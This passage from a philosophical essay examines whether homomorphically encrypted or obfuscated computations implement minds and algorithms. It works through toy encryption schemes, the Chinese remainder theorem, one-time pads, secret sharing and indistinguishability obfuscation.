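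Taylor finds the option that mind exceeds reality the least intuitive. She explains in a reply that when we see the result of a hard computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume the computation happened somewhere, but this option leaves nowhere for it to have happened. Extra computing power seems to her to raise the fewest conceptual problems, although it would then be puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing. She calls the option of extra information "fun to imagine". She thinks it would be dogmatic to be confident in either of these two, and admits, "Honestly, I don't know what to think at this point." She still mainly thinks that one of them is true, and therefore that strict physicalism is false.

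### Hard to compute, but still determined

The bitcoin comparison is mistaken because no hard computation took place. Alice's memory came to hold a 1 through a single addition, which didn't require anyone to compute h, just as multiplying two primes doesn't require factoring the product. The difficulty of computing h is the difficulty of reading her memory from outside. If that is right, there is no missing computation to locate.

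J Bostock, a commenter, finds the option that mind exceeds reality the most intuitive, because he sees no reason why knowing the physical state of his brain should let someone efficiently compute its contents. Taylor answers that this option concerns an observer who knows all of reality, not just the physics. She evidently expects that if mental states are real, a complete description of reality will contain them in a form that is feasible to extract. Someone who thinks the description only has to determine the facts, however hard they are to extract, need not choose between her other two options.

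Another commenter makes this objection using a rainbow. A person looking at a rainbow knows how it appears to her, but an observer who knew the state of every water droplet and light wave might be unable to compute that appearance efficiently. That would not mean that rainbows exceed physics, because the physical state still determines the appearance, even if an outside observer can't reconstruct it efficiently.

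Taylor replies that it isn't obvious the rainbow is hard to reconstruct, since nothing in it resembles encryption. She says the same about other cases. Turbulence is hard to predict, but one can read a fluid's present flow from the present positions and velocities of its particles. A cell-by-cell scan of a small animal would be hard to interpret, but probably not exponentially hard. If the rainbow's appearance turned out to be infeasible to compute, she would count that as another case of her problem rather than a refutation of it.

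She seems right about the rainbow. One can trace light through droplets in a number of steps that grows modestly with the number of droplets, and nothing suggests that the eye and brain add cryptographic difficulty. But the objection doesn't depend on the rainbow, because Taylor already assumes that the physical state determines the mental state. She therefore agrees that physics can determine a fact that is infeasible to compute. She also accepts that some such facts are harmless, such as the first n digits of Chaitin's constant, where n is the number of atoms in a table. No program can generate the digits of this constant indefinitely, so nobody could compute this property of the table from its physical state, but nobody observes it either. She is troubled by facts that are infeasible to compute but that someone nevertheless observes.

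The answer then depends on what counts as observing. Adele Lopez, also commenting on the post, suggests setting consciousness aside and considering a simulated robot with sensors and some basic logic, which in a sense "knows" about its surroundings. She expects that many different functions could map physical states to the robot's sensor states, including contrived ones on which the robot would exceed reality, and that in practice we favor the ones with shorter descriptions. Taylor replies that she is mainly concerned with beliefs, and talks about consciousness because past discussions did. She assumes there is a correct function, whether or not anyone knows it.

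The robot shows that the puzzle is about implementation. With one light sensor and one bit of memory, it can do the same addition as Alice, adding 714 and 10,102 to get 10,816. Saying that it has registered the light means that 10,816 leaves an odd remainder when divided by 101. At full size this is infeasible to discover, but it is still an ordinary arithmetical fact about a number in a register. It gives us little reason to think reality contains extra information or extra computing power. A conscious observer might give us a better reason, but the argument would then rest on a claim about consciousness, not on the encryption.

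### Sending in an observer

The commenter Livengood suggests a way for Taylor's all-knowing observer to find out what an encrypted mind is thinking. The observer encrypts a copy of itself under the same key and runs the copy homomorphically, with the encrypted mind's states as its input. The copy can then examine those states from inside the encryption. This is Gottesman's scenario with a mind in place of the emails. If several minds were encrypted under different keys, the observer would need a layer of encryption for each.

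Livengood later worried that the observer might lack the public encryption key, since a server needs only the evaluation key to run a simulation, and some schemes may not let anyone derive one from the other. That shouldn't matter, because the observer doesn't need to keep its own thoughts secret and can use ciphertexts that hide nothing. In the toy scheme, 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so it is a valid encryption of 1, and 0 is a valid encryption of 0. The common lattice-based schemes have similar trivial ciphertexts.

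This doesn't give the outside observer a way to compute h, because whatever the copy learns stays encrypted. But it gives a reason to doubt Taylor's tenth step. Anyone who accepts that an encrypted mind knows its own thoughts should accept that an encrypted observer can know them too, after a feasible amount of computation starting from the physical state. Getting the result in plaintext remains infeasible. Gottesman's distinction between learning and decrypting therefore applies to Taylor's observer as well as to Alice.

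A later comment on another LessWrong post, *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, is evidently by Taylor, since it cites her earlier writing. The commenter says encrypted consciousness is not paradoxical and compares it to a language model, which in one sense receives patterns of voltages as input but needn't feel them. Another commenter there thinks encryption is mostly incidental, because finding a mind in ordinary hardware already requires decoding something that looks nothing like a mind. The two tasks are the same in kind, but cryptographers design encryption to make decoding infeasible, and we have no evidence that decoding brains or ordinary computers is infeasible.

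### Who has to be able to find the map

Taylor's function h has to work for every encrypted mind without any of the keys, while an implementation map only has to work for one machine and may contain that machine's key. So the difficulty of computing h is evidence against implementation only if we require that someone be able to find the map efficiently.

This requirement doesn't settle whether the computer in Gottesman's scenario implements Alice reading the emails, because it doesn't specify who must be able to find the map. If only outside observers count, none of them can find it, so the computer doesn't implement her and there is nothing to explain. But suppose the computer passes the simulated Alice the encrypted copy of the secret key that it uses for bootstrapping, along with a description of its own hardware. If the computer implements Alice, she can read the secret key and write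 down the map, so the requirement is met. If it doesn't, there is nobody inside to find the map and nobody outside can, so the requirement isn't met. Both answers are consistent with the requirement.

One could avoid this by counting only finders who are not themselves encrypted. That is reasonable for the thesis about physics, because solving a problem for someone means giving her an answer she can read, but it works less well for implementation. Suppose Leifer's whole population has moved into the encryption, and one of them builds a two-bit counter from simulated wires. Her neighbors can find its implementation map by looking at the voltages, as we would. The amended rule excludes them as finders, so the counter implements nothing because people outside lack a key that nobody inside needs. If our universe were running encrypted on someone else's machine, the same rule would apply to our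 own computers, and we might have no way to find out whether it was.

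## One ciphertext that decrypts to two different computations

The encrypted computations discussed so far each have one correct key. Anna Wegloop and Peter Vach consider a ciphertext that decrypts to one input under one key and to a different input under another. A machine computing on this ciphertext performs one series of operations, but the result can be decrypted in two ways. Wegloop and Vach use this to argue that a machine's behavior cannot determine what it experiences.

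The argument assumes that a computer simulating a brain having an experience produces that experience, that encrypting the simulation doesn't change this, and that the machine's entire physical behavior during the run determines which experience it produces.

Suppose a ciphertext decrypts under one key to a simulation of a brain looking at a red ball, and under a second key to a simulation of a brain looking at a blue ball. The machine runs the simulation once. Someone with the first key can show that the run simulates seeing red, so by the first two assumptions it produces that experience. Someone with the second key can show the same for blue. But the machine behaved in only one way, so producing both experiences contradicts the assumption that its behavior determines a single experience. Wegloop and Vach consider avoiding the contradiction by accepting that a run produces every experience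 someone could read it as simulating.

### The keys 3 and 5

The example uses the keys 3 and 5. Decrypting a number means dividing it by a key and taking the remainder. Each ciphertext encodes a pair of bits, one for each key.

| Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |

Suppose the machine multiplies 10 by 16 and gets 160. Under key 3, both factors encrypt 1, and 160 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the machine has correctly computed 1 AND 1. Under key 5, the factors encrypt 0 and 1, and 160 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, so the machine has correctly computed 0 AND 1.

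NOT and XOR also work under both keys. Subtracting a ciphertext from 16 flips both of its bits, and x + y − 2xy gives the XOR of x and y. The machine can keep its numbers small by working modulo 15, writing 15 for 0 and 16 for 1 to match the table. It can then run two copies of the two-bit counter, using the same NOT and XOR at each tick as before.

| Tick | High-bit ciphertext | Low-bit ciphertext | Count under key 3 | Count under key 5 |
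|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

At the first tick, for example, the new low bit is 16 − 10 = 6. The new high bit is 6 + 10 − 120 = −104, which is 1 modulo 15, so the machine writes 16.

### Two computations side by side

The example has a more ordinary explanation, which is not Wegloop and Vach's own. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number modulo 15 amounts to a pair of remainders, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. Adding or multiplying two such numbers adds or multiplies their remainders modulo 3 and, separately, their remainders modulo 5. The machine therefore performs both computations, just as it would if it kept the two remainders in separate registers.

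The four ciphertexts all follow one formula. Modulo 15, the pair (a, b) becomes 10a + 6b. Multiplying two of these gives

(10a + 6b)(10a′ + 6b′) = 100aa′ + 60(ab′ + a′b) + 36bb′.

Modulo 15, 100 is 10 and 36 is 6. The terms that would mix the two computations disappear because their coefficient, 10 × 6 = 60, is a multiple of 15. The result is therefore 10aa′ + 6bb′.

The formula also shows that both inputs were supplied, because nobody can write down 10a + 6b without choosing both a and b. An owner who cares only about the first counter can set b to 0 in every ciphertext, but the machine will still run the second counter, starting from 0. The two computations can also follow different programs. For example, if the machine flips the low bit by taking its XOR with 10 instead of subtracting it from 16, only the bit under key 3 changes.

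The second computation also requires the machine to store more bits. A number modulo 15 takes four bits, while the separate remainders modulo 3 and 5 would take two and three. With longer keys, the combined number is about as long as all the separate remainders put together.

Practical homomorphic encryption relies on the same kind of packing. *Fully Homomorphic SIMD Operations* (Smart and Vercauteren, 2011) showed how to apply one encrypted operation to many values at once. (SIMD stands for "single instruction, multiple data", an old technique in ordinary processors.) The software library HElib, described in Halevi and Shoup's *Algorithms in HElib*, makes heavy use of this method.

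Cheon, Coron and colleagues, in *Batch Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, do this with the full-size version of the toy scheme. They replace the single secret key with a list of secret primes and use the Chinese remainder theorem to build a ciphertext that has a small noisy remainder for each prime. With the keys 101 and 103, for instance, 5,360 leaves remainders of 7 and 4, so it encrypts 1 under the first key and 0 under the second. The number 106 leaves 5 and 3, so it encrypts 1 under both. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 568,160, which leaves 35 and 12 and so decrypts to 1 and 0, the products of the encrypted bits under each key.

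As in the toy scheme, the noise is needed for security. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *CRT-based Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, trace encryption by remainders to one of the 1978 proposals of Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos. An attacker can break that proposal with a single known pair of plaintext and ciphertext. The version with keys 3 and 5 is weak too, because 10 and 15 both encrypt 0 under key 5 and their greatest common divisor is 5. Adding noise lets Cheon and colleagues prove their scheme secure, assuming a version of the near-multiples problem is hard, so a double reading does not depend on weak encryption.

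As a test, they encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher, while keeping everything under homomorphic encryption. One run handled up to 531 blocks in parallel, averaging about 12 minutes per block. The owner normally holds all the secret primes. If the owner gave each prime to a different person, each could decrypt a different part of the work, as in Wegloop and Vach's case. But it would still be clear that the server had computed AES on all the blocks.

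### What is left of the argument

The contradiction depends on the assumption that a machine's behavior determines a single experience. The behavior in one run can determine both experiences, so that any machine that behaved in exactly the same way would produce the same two. This is a modest form of the escape, and Chalmers already allows the equivalent for implementation, where one system can run two programs.

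Shagrir gives an unencrypted example, a gate whose wires can carry a low, middle or high voltage. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this is an AND gate. If middle also counts as 1, it is an OR gate. A second gate outputs the lower of its two input levels and is an AND gate on both readings. When both its inputs are middle, it computes 0 AND 0 on one reading and 1 AND 1 on the other. Shagrir argues that, with enough gates like these, one could build a machine that runs two equally complex automata, or two copies of one automaton in different states. Here too, the physical signal carries a bit for each reading, because its three levels can distinguish three of the four possible pairs of bits.

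Wegloop and Vach's argument defeats the view that each run implements exactly one computation. It is also a problem for anyone who holds that the right computation is enough for a mind. Shagrir thinks that the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effect on what the system does. In *Can a brain possess two minds*, he argues that the result undermines the idea that mental facts depend on physical ones. If a device that decrypts with key 3 controls a robot's arm, the simulation under key 5 never moves it. That is a problem for a theory of minds, but it doesn't count against implementation, because each state of the second simulation still leads to the next and someone could connect a second arm through key 5.

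The full version of the escape is riskier because it covers every experience that someone could read the run as simulating, even those nobody put in. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that a machine carrying out one computation also carries out many alternative ones. He gives a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes it into the results for every other possible input. He concludes that either a computer with a mind has many contradictory minds or thinking is not computation, and he chooses the second option, at least for humans.

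Stoica counts encryption among his examples of reinterpretation, but the decoding in his program differs from decryption with a second key. His machine runs on one input and gives the same output whichever other input we ask about, so we could run it once, keep the output and never use the machine again. If the decoder can still produce the result for each new input, it must be doing the computing, unless some symmetry in the program makes all its results easy to get from one. In the example with 3 and 5, by contrast, the decoder only takes a remainder.

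*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) reaches the similar-sounding conclusion that many systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on how we decode their states. The proof uses systems that can imitate a universal Turing machine, which takes a program p and an input x and produces p(x). To read such a system as a machine for one program, we consider only the starting states that encode that program. The argument is correct, but it concerns what the system does from different starting states. Whoever prepares the starting state chooses the program, so the argument doesn't show that one run performs infinitely many computations.

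Fresco, Copeland and Wolf hold in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that a system's dynamics do not determine which function it computes, except in special cases. Shagrir's first gate is one such indeterminate system. Whether this indeterminacy amounts to triviality depends on how many functions the same dynamics can be read as computing.

### Counting the keys

A decryption procedure with n-bit keys can decrypt a ciphertext in at most 2ⁿ ways, one for each key. A program with an m-bit state has 2ᵐ possible states. With 128-bit keys and a 1,000-bit state, the keys can produce at most one in 2⁸⁷² of the possible states from a given ciphertext, so someone who wants to find a particular state there will almost certainly fail. Inventing new encryption schemes doesn't help much, since fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ decryption maps have descriptions shorter than 500 bits.

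That count covers only a single moment. A reading must also follow the program's rules at every later step under the same key, and if the state is large, very few wrong keys will produce a reading that does so for long.

When the numbers are small, the same ciphertexts often decrypt to a working computation under more than one key by chance. In the earlier example, a server added ciphertexts, starting from 406 and 510, and the results decrypted under the key 101 to the counts 1, 2, 3, 0, 1. Of the 32 odd seven-bit keys, six decrypt those ciphertexts to a counter that works correctly over all four ticks. Key 99 gives the same counts as key 101, key 85 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, and keys 123, 125 and 127 all give 2, 3, 0, 1, 2. The extra counters appear because the server only added numbers, and addition works the same way under every key as long as the noise stays small.

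According to the forum comment, a run that could continue indefinitely without its public key would yield exponentially many simulations for the work of one. The toy server did nothing that depended on the number 101, and its single run did produce several counters, but they can't continue indefinitely. The count goes wrong at the fifth tick under key 123, at the eleventh under the real key, and at the thirteenth under key 127.

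To keep computing, the server needs public information made from the real key, and using that information causes errors when the result is decrypted under other keys. For example, 10,102 is a published encryption of 0 under 101. Adding it to 406 gives 10,508, which leaves a remainder of 4 under 101 and so still decrypts to 0. Under 127, the remainder goes from 25 to 94, so the decrypted bit changes from 1 to 0. Bootstrapping likewise uses an encrypted copy of the real key. This explains why the known schemes don't produce exponentially many lasting simulations, though it doesn't prove that every possible scheme must work this way.

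### A key as long as the message

Counting keys cannot rule out a second meaningful decryption if the key is as long as the message. A one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing each bit with the matching bit of a random key, called the pad. The ciphertext 0110 decrypts to 0101 under the pad 0011 and to 1111 under the pad 1001. For every four-bit message, exactly one pad decrypts this ciphertext to that message. Without the pad, an attacker with unlimited computing time can learn only the message's length from the ciphertext.

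We can get any reading of the ciphertext by choosing the right pad, but specifying that pad takes as much information as writing the reading down. If we choose a new pad for each step of a run, the list of pads does the same job as Putnam's table for the rock. This makes implementation trivial again, but only because the key is long enough to contain the whole computation.

Someone might instead choose one pad at the start and let the machine compute on the padded bits. This works for XOR. If the messages are a and b and the pads are r and s, then, writing ⊕ for XOR,

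(a ⊕ r) ⊕ (b ⊕ s) = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (r ⊕ s).

The result is a ⊕ b, encrypted under the new pad r ⊕ s, which the key-holder can work out without knowing the messages. For AND, which is multiplication of bits, we get

(a ⊕ r)(b ⊕ s) = ab ⊕ as ⊕ rb ⊕ rs.

To recover ab, the key-holder has to remove as ⊕ rb ⊕ rs, which depends on the messages.

No other operation on the two padded bits avoids this. Suppose one always returned ab under a new pad that depended only on r and s. When both pads are 0, the operation acts directly on a and b, so it must be AND, perhaps with its output always flipped. When r is 1 and s is 0, the machine holds a ⊕ 1 and b, and the same operation gives (a ⊕ 1)b = ab ⊕ b, perhaps flipped. The new pad would then have to depend on b, which contradicts the assumption. The machine could instead return both padded bits for the key-holder to decrypt and AND together, but this is the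 degenerate scheme again, in which the decoder does the computation.

The two-bit counter needs only XOR and NOT, so it can run under a pad, and any plain counter can be read as if it were running under one. Suppose its wires hold 01, a count of 1. Under the pad 11, they read as 10, a count of 2. At the next tick, the wires hold 10. The same XOR updates the pad to 01, so the reading is 11, a count of 3. Each of the four possible pads gives a different starting count. For a program with an N-bit state that uses only XOR and NOT, one run therefore has 2ᴺ valid readings, as in the forum commenter's scenario.

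However, these readings save no work. To follow the pad through the run, the decoder has to apply the program's own XORs to it. Any shortcut for finding the pad after a million steps would also find the program's state without the machine. A complexity-bounded criterion can reject the extra readings for this reason, but limiting the length of the map or the time to decode one state may not be enough. The criterion also has to require that the machine make the answer easier to find.

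### Two machines with one share each

One machine can't compute AND under a one-time pad, but two machines can together. The technique, called secret sharing, splits each bit into two shares, as with the counter that ran in two galaxies. One machine holds the padded bit and the other holds the pad. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* explains how the machines can run any circuit on these shares using the Goldreich–Micali–Wigderson protocol.

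XOR and NOT work as they did for the split counter, without any communication. For AND, if the machines hold a₁ and b₁ and a₂ and b₂, they need shares of

(a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁.

Each machine can compute one of the first two terms on its own. The last two combine bits from both machines and, unlike the cross terms modulo 15, do not disappear, so the machines have to communicate.

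Suppose the first machine holds a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0, and the second holds a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1, so that a and b are both 1. The first machine picks a random bit as its share of the answer, say 1. It then computes the share the second machine would need for each pair of bits that machine might hold, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 1 for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The second machine gets the entry for its own pair, 01, by oblivious transfer, a procedure that hides the other entries from the second machine and hides its choice from the first. That entry is 0. The XOR of the two shares, 1 and 0, is 1, which equals 1 AND 1.

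The machines can do most of this work before they know the inputs. In a method that Beaver introduced in 1992, they start with shares of two random bits, u and v, and of their product, uv. To multiply a by b, they reveal d = a ⊕ u and e = b ⊕ v to each other, which gives nothing away because u and v are random. They then use their shares to compute

ab = de ⊕ dv ⊕ eu ⊕ uv.

Each AND uses up one such set of random bits, but the machines still have to exchange d and e during the run.

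Neither machine alone implements the original program, because the shares it holds are equally consistent with every possible message. The two machines together do implement it, because the map from their joint state to the program's state is just an XOR, and changing a share on either machine changes the later results as the program requires.

The two halves of the split counter never had to communicate. But if we add the register that holds 1 whenever the count is 3, the machines must compute the AND of the count's two bits. They could share Beaver's random bits before separating, but each would still have to wait for a signal from the other galaxy to update the register.

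## An obfuscated program and the algorithm it was made from

Homomorphic encryption hides a program's data but not the program, and the results come out encrypted. Obfuscation hides the program and leaves its input and output readable, so anyone can use the program without a key, but nobody can feasibly work out how it computes the output. A user of an obfuscated sorting program can enter 4, 2, 3, 1 and get back 1, 2, 3, 4, but she can't find out which sorting method its author used.

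We needed a key even to see that the encrypted counter was counting. With an obfuscated program, anyone can check the function by running it on some inputs, so only the algorithm is in doubt.

### Programs that give away their own secrets

Ideally, having an obfuscated program's code would be no more useful than being allowed to use the program on someone else's computer. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this the virtual black-box property. Suppose an efficient attacker A examines the obfuscated circuit O(C) and answers some yes-or-no question about it. The obfuscator has the property if, for every such attacker, some efficient simulator S does almost as well just by submitting inputs to C and looking at the outputs:

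|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[Sᶜ = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here |C|, which the simulator also receives, is the size of C, and α is a negligible function. The obfuscated circuit must also compute the same function as C and be at most polynomially larger.

Barak and colleagues proved, in work first published in 2001, that no obfuscator can turn every program into a form whose code reveals nothing about the algorithm beyond what the program's outputs reveal.

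Their proof uses two programs, a lock and a tester, that share a password. The lock returns a secret reply, say 0110, when given the password 1101, and returns 0000 for any other input. The tester takes a program, runs it on 1101, and returns 1 if the result is 0110 and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can feed the lock to the tester and get a 1. If the lock were a dummy that always returned 0000, the tester would return 0.

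Black-box access doesn't let her do this. With a 128-bit password, every guess she tries on the lock will almost certainly return zeros, just as the dummy would. The tester doesn't help either, because it takes a program as input and she has no code for the lock. Barak and colleagues combine the pair into a single program by adding a switch bit that selects the lock or the tester. Anyone with the code can then run the tester half on the lock half.

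Circuits pose a further difficulty because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and its own obfuscated code may be too long to fit. The circuit version of the tester therefore outputs the encrypted password and performs single logical operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then run the obfuscated lock gate by gate on the encrypted password and use the tester to check whether the result encrypts the right reply.

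A stronger version of the theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. It shows that there is a family of programs whose source code one can efficiently rebuild from any efficient program that computes the same function, even though black-box access reveals practically nothing about the source. For this family, recovering a program's source from a machine is not good evidence that the machine runs that program. The function determines the source, so the procedure returns the same source even if the machine computes the function by a quite different method.

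### Two sorting circuits

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their impossibility proof doesn't rule out. An obfuscator meets it if, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size k and compute the same function, every efficient test T satisfies

|Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, explain the idea with the polynomial (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶. It expands to a sum of eight terms, beginning with 32x¹⁵y + 1120x¹³y³. Publishing the expanded form hides which formula it came from, because every formula for this polynomial expands to the same form. But with many variables, the expanded form can be exponentially long. An indistinguishability obfuscator instead produces what they call a pseudocanonical form. Different formulas for the same polynomial may produce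 different results, but no efficient test can determine which result came from which formula, even given both formulas.

For example, two circuits can sort four numbers using different algorithms. Both consist of comparators, which compare the numbers at two positions in the list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The bubble circuit compares neighbors and moves the largest number to the end, then the next largest, and so on. The merge circuit sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. The bubble circuit needs six comparators and the merge circuit only five, so the merge circuit repeats its fifth to make the two circuits equal in size.

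| Step | Bubble circuit compares positions | Resulting list | Merge circuit compares positions | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4, 2, 3, 1 | | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
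| 6 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In plain form, the circuits are easy to tell apart by their lists after the second step. Once someone has obfuscated them, no efficient test of the code, or of a running machine built from it, can tell them apart. A tester might give the machine a thousand lists and record the voltage on every wire, but anyone with the code can simulate all of this efficiently, so a successful test of the machine could be turned into a successful test of the code.

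If a criterion requires that someone be able to find the implementation map efficiently, the choice of source circuit makes no difference to which algorithm the machine implements. Suppose an efficient search program could examine a machine made from the bubble circuit and produce a map to that circuit's states. We could check the map by running the machine on some random lists, decoding its state at each step and comparing it with the bubble circuit's. If the search succeeded less often on machines made from the merge circuit, this check would be an efficient way to tell the two kinds of machine apart, which iO rules out. So the search must succeed about equally often on both.

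We can make the same comparison between a table and a rule. The two-bit counter's next state is a function with only four possible inputs. One circuit stores the answers 01, 10, 11 and 00 and selects the one for the given input. Another computes the answer by rule, using one flip and one XOR. After padding and obfuscation, no efficient test can tell whether a circuit came from the table or the rule. Anyone can still learn the whole function by trying all four inputs, so the obfuscation hides only the method.

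The definition applies only to source programs of the same size. A table for a function with a 64-bit input would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the author would have to pad the rule to the table's size before iO guaranteed that their obfuscated versions were hard to tell apart. An obfuscated program's size may therefore still be a clue to the algorithm behind it.

Although iO looks much weaker than the virtual black-box property, Barak and colleagues show that it hides as much as any other obfuscator can. Suppose another obfuscator hides some fact about C by turning it into C′. Since C and C′ compute the same function, applying iO to C, padded to the size of C′, gives a result indistinguishable from applying iO to C′. iO must therefore hide the fact too, because anyone who could learn it from the obfuscated C could also learn it from C′ by applying iO to C′ first.

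### Obfuscators that erase the source

The machine's wires carry the values in the obfuscated circuit, step by step, so it implements that circuit by any criterion that ordinary computers satisfy. It therefore runs some sorting algorithm, rather than only computing a function. The definition of iO doesn't settle whether it also implements the source.

An obfuscator could accept only six-comparator circuits that sort four numbers, and return the bubble circuit for every one of them. It would satisfy the definition of iO perfectly for this class, because its output has the right function and size and is identical for every input circuit. A machine built from the merge circuit this way runs the bubble algorithm, and anyone can follow its steps. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) note in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* that the same method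 works for any class of circuits with a standard form that can be computed efficiently.

Barak and colleagues describe a version for all circuits. Given a circuit C, the procedure goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. A variant starts with the smallest circuits and works up. In both cases, two equivalent sources of equal size produce the same circuit, so even an observer with unlimited time couldn't tell which source it came from.

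The variant that looks for the smallest circuit would turn Chalmers's prime-tester, which always outputs zero, into a circuit that outputs zero without testing for primes. For the sorting circuits, the result might match the bubble circuit, the merge circuit or neither, but it would be the same whichever one the author started with. The choice of starting circuit would then be a fact about the machine's history and not about what it does.

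This procedure is efficient only if P = NP. For any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, we can build a circuit that outputs 1 if its input is a solution and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the circuit always outputs 0, so the procedure returns the same result for it as for a circuit of equal size designed to always output 0. With a fast version of the procedure, we could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Conversely, if P = NP, the search for the first equivalent circuit is feasible. But secure homomorphic encryption would then be impossible, because finding the secret key is also a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

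### An obfuscator that keeps the source running

Garg and colleagues take almost the opposite approach and have the machine run the source circuit under homomorphic encryption. The obfuscator generates two independent sets of keys, here called gold and silver. It writes the source circuit as a string of bits and encrypts the string once under each key. It also writes a small program containing the gold secret key and obfuscates it by a separate method that works only for shallow circuits, in which no path from input to output passes through many gates. The finished product consists of the two encrypted circuits, the public keys and the small obfuscated program.

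To run the obfuscated program on an input such as 4, 2, 3, 1, the user's computer homomorphically evaluates a universal circuit, which can run any circuit up to a certain size, on each encrypted copy of the source. This gives one answer encrypted under the gold key and another under the silver key. The computer records every bit it produces and passes the record and both answers to the small program. The small program checks that each recorded bit follows from earlier ones. If the record is correct, it decrypts the gold answer and outputs 1, 2, 3, 4. Otherwise it outputs 0.

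Checking the record needs only a shallow circuit, because all of its steps can be checked at the same time, whereas the original computation had to perform them in order. Decryption is also shallow in suitable schemes. To obfuscate the small program, Garg and colleagues convert it into a long product of matrices, with two matrices available at each position and an input bit that selects between them. The product is the identity matrix exactly when the output is 0. The obfuscator disguises the matrices with random ones that cancel out, so that M₁M₂M₃, for example, becomes

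(M₁R₁)(R₁⁻¹M₂R₂)(R₂⁻¹M₃).

It also encodes the entries so that the user can combine them in the intended way but not read them.

The rest of the machine works like the encrypted counter, in that anyone with the gold key can decrypt the states of the universal circuit as it runs. If the author started with the bubble circuit, the decrypted states include the lists 2, 4, 3, 1 and 2, 3, 4, 1. If she started with the merge circuit, they include 2, 4, 3, 1 and 2, 4, 1, 3. This decryption map is short and fast, and it doesn't do the sorting. So by a criterion that allows the map to contain the key, the machine implements its source circuit twice, once under each key.

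The gold key is inside the machine, but a user can't use it to read these intermediate lists. The small program decrypts only a final answer that comes with a complete record, and no efficient method can extract the key from its code. The machine uses its own key every time it gives an answer, unlike a server whose key is on a card beside it or in another galaxy.

The question about algorithms is unusually clear in the security proof, which goes through a series of machines. The table shows these machines for the sorting example.

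| Machine | Circuit encrypted under gold | Circuit encrypted under silver | Key in the small program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bubble | Bubble | Gold |
| 2 | Bubble | Merge | Gold |
| 3 | Bubble | Merge | Silver |
| 4 | Merge | Merge | Silver |
| 5 | Merge | Merge | Gold |

Machines 1 and 2 differ only in what the silver ciphertext contains. Neither contains the silver secret key, so telling them apart would require breaking the encryption. Machines 2 and 3 differ only in the small program, which gives the same output in both for every possible input, because a correct record guarantees honest evaluation and both circuits sort correctly. The security of the small program's obfuscation therefore makes these machines indistinguishable. The step from 3 to 4 changes the gold ciphertext while the gold secret key is absent, and the step from 4 to 5 changes the small program again. Since no efficient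 test can detect any of these steps, no efficient test can distinguish machine 1 from machine 5.

Machines 2 and 3 both run the two sorting algorithms side by side, like the machine that counted under the keys 3 and 5. Machine 2 takes its answer from the bubble circuit, and Machine 3 takes its answer from the merge circuit. If we accept maps that contain the key, each description of where the answer comes from is true of one machine and false of the other. An observer with unlimited time could confirm this by breaking the encryption. So the lack of an efficient test doesn't show that there is no fact about the algorithm, unless we already require implementation maps to be feasible to find.

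### Disabled features and altered records

Garg and colleagues suggest a commercial use for iO that raises the same question. A software company wants to sell a cheap version of its product with some features missing. Removing the code for these features is laborious, so the company switches them off at the interface and obfuscates the result. By the definition of iO, customers can't distinguish this program from an obfuscated version of equal size in which programmers actually removed the code.

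In Garg and colleagues' construction, the disabled features still run, because a homomorphic evaluation can't skip unused branches. The customer's computer would do the work of the full product and discard much of it. Chalmers's prime-tester would also still test numbers in encrypted form before outputting zero. A program obfuscated by the smallest-circuit method would do none of this work.

A watermark is another part of a program that doesn't affect its function. A vendor hides an identifying mark in each copy of a program and can later extract it. Barak and colleagues show that if efficient iO exists, even a weak form of this scheme must fail. If the vendor could extract the mark from an obfuscated copy, the extraction procedure would distinguish that copy from an obfuscated program that never had a mark, which iO rules out. The smallest-circuit method removes the mark, while Garg and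 colleagues' method keeps it in the encrypted source, where the vendor can't read it.

The check on the record also affects what would happen if someone altered the machine's state. Suppose someone replaces a ciphertext halfway through a run with another encryption of the same bit. The evaluation still produces values that decrypt to the right lists. But the new ciphertext doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so the small program rejects the record and outputs 0.

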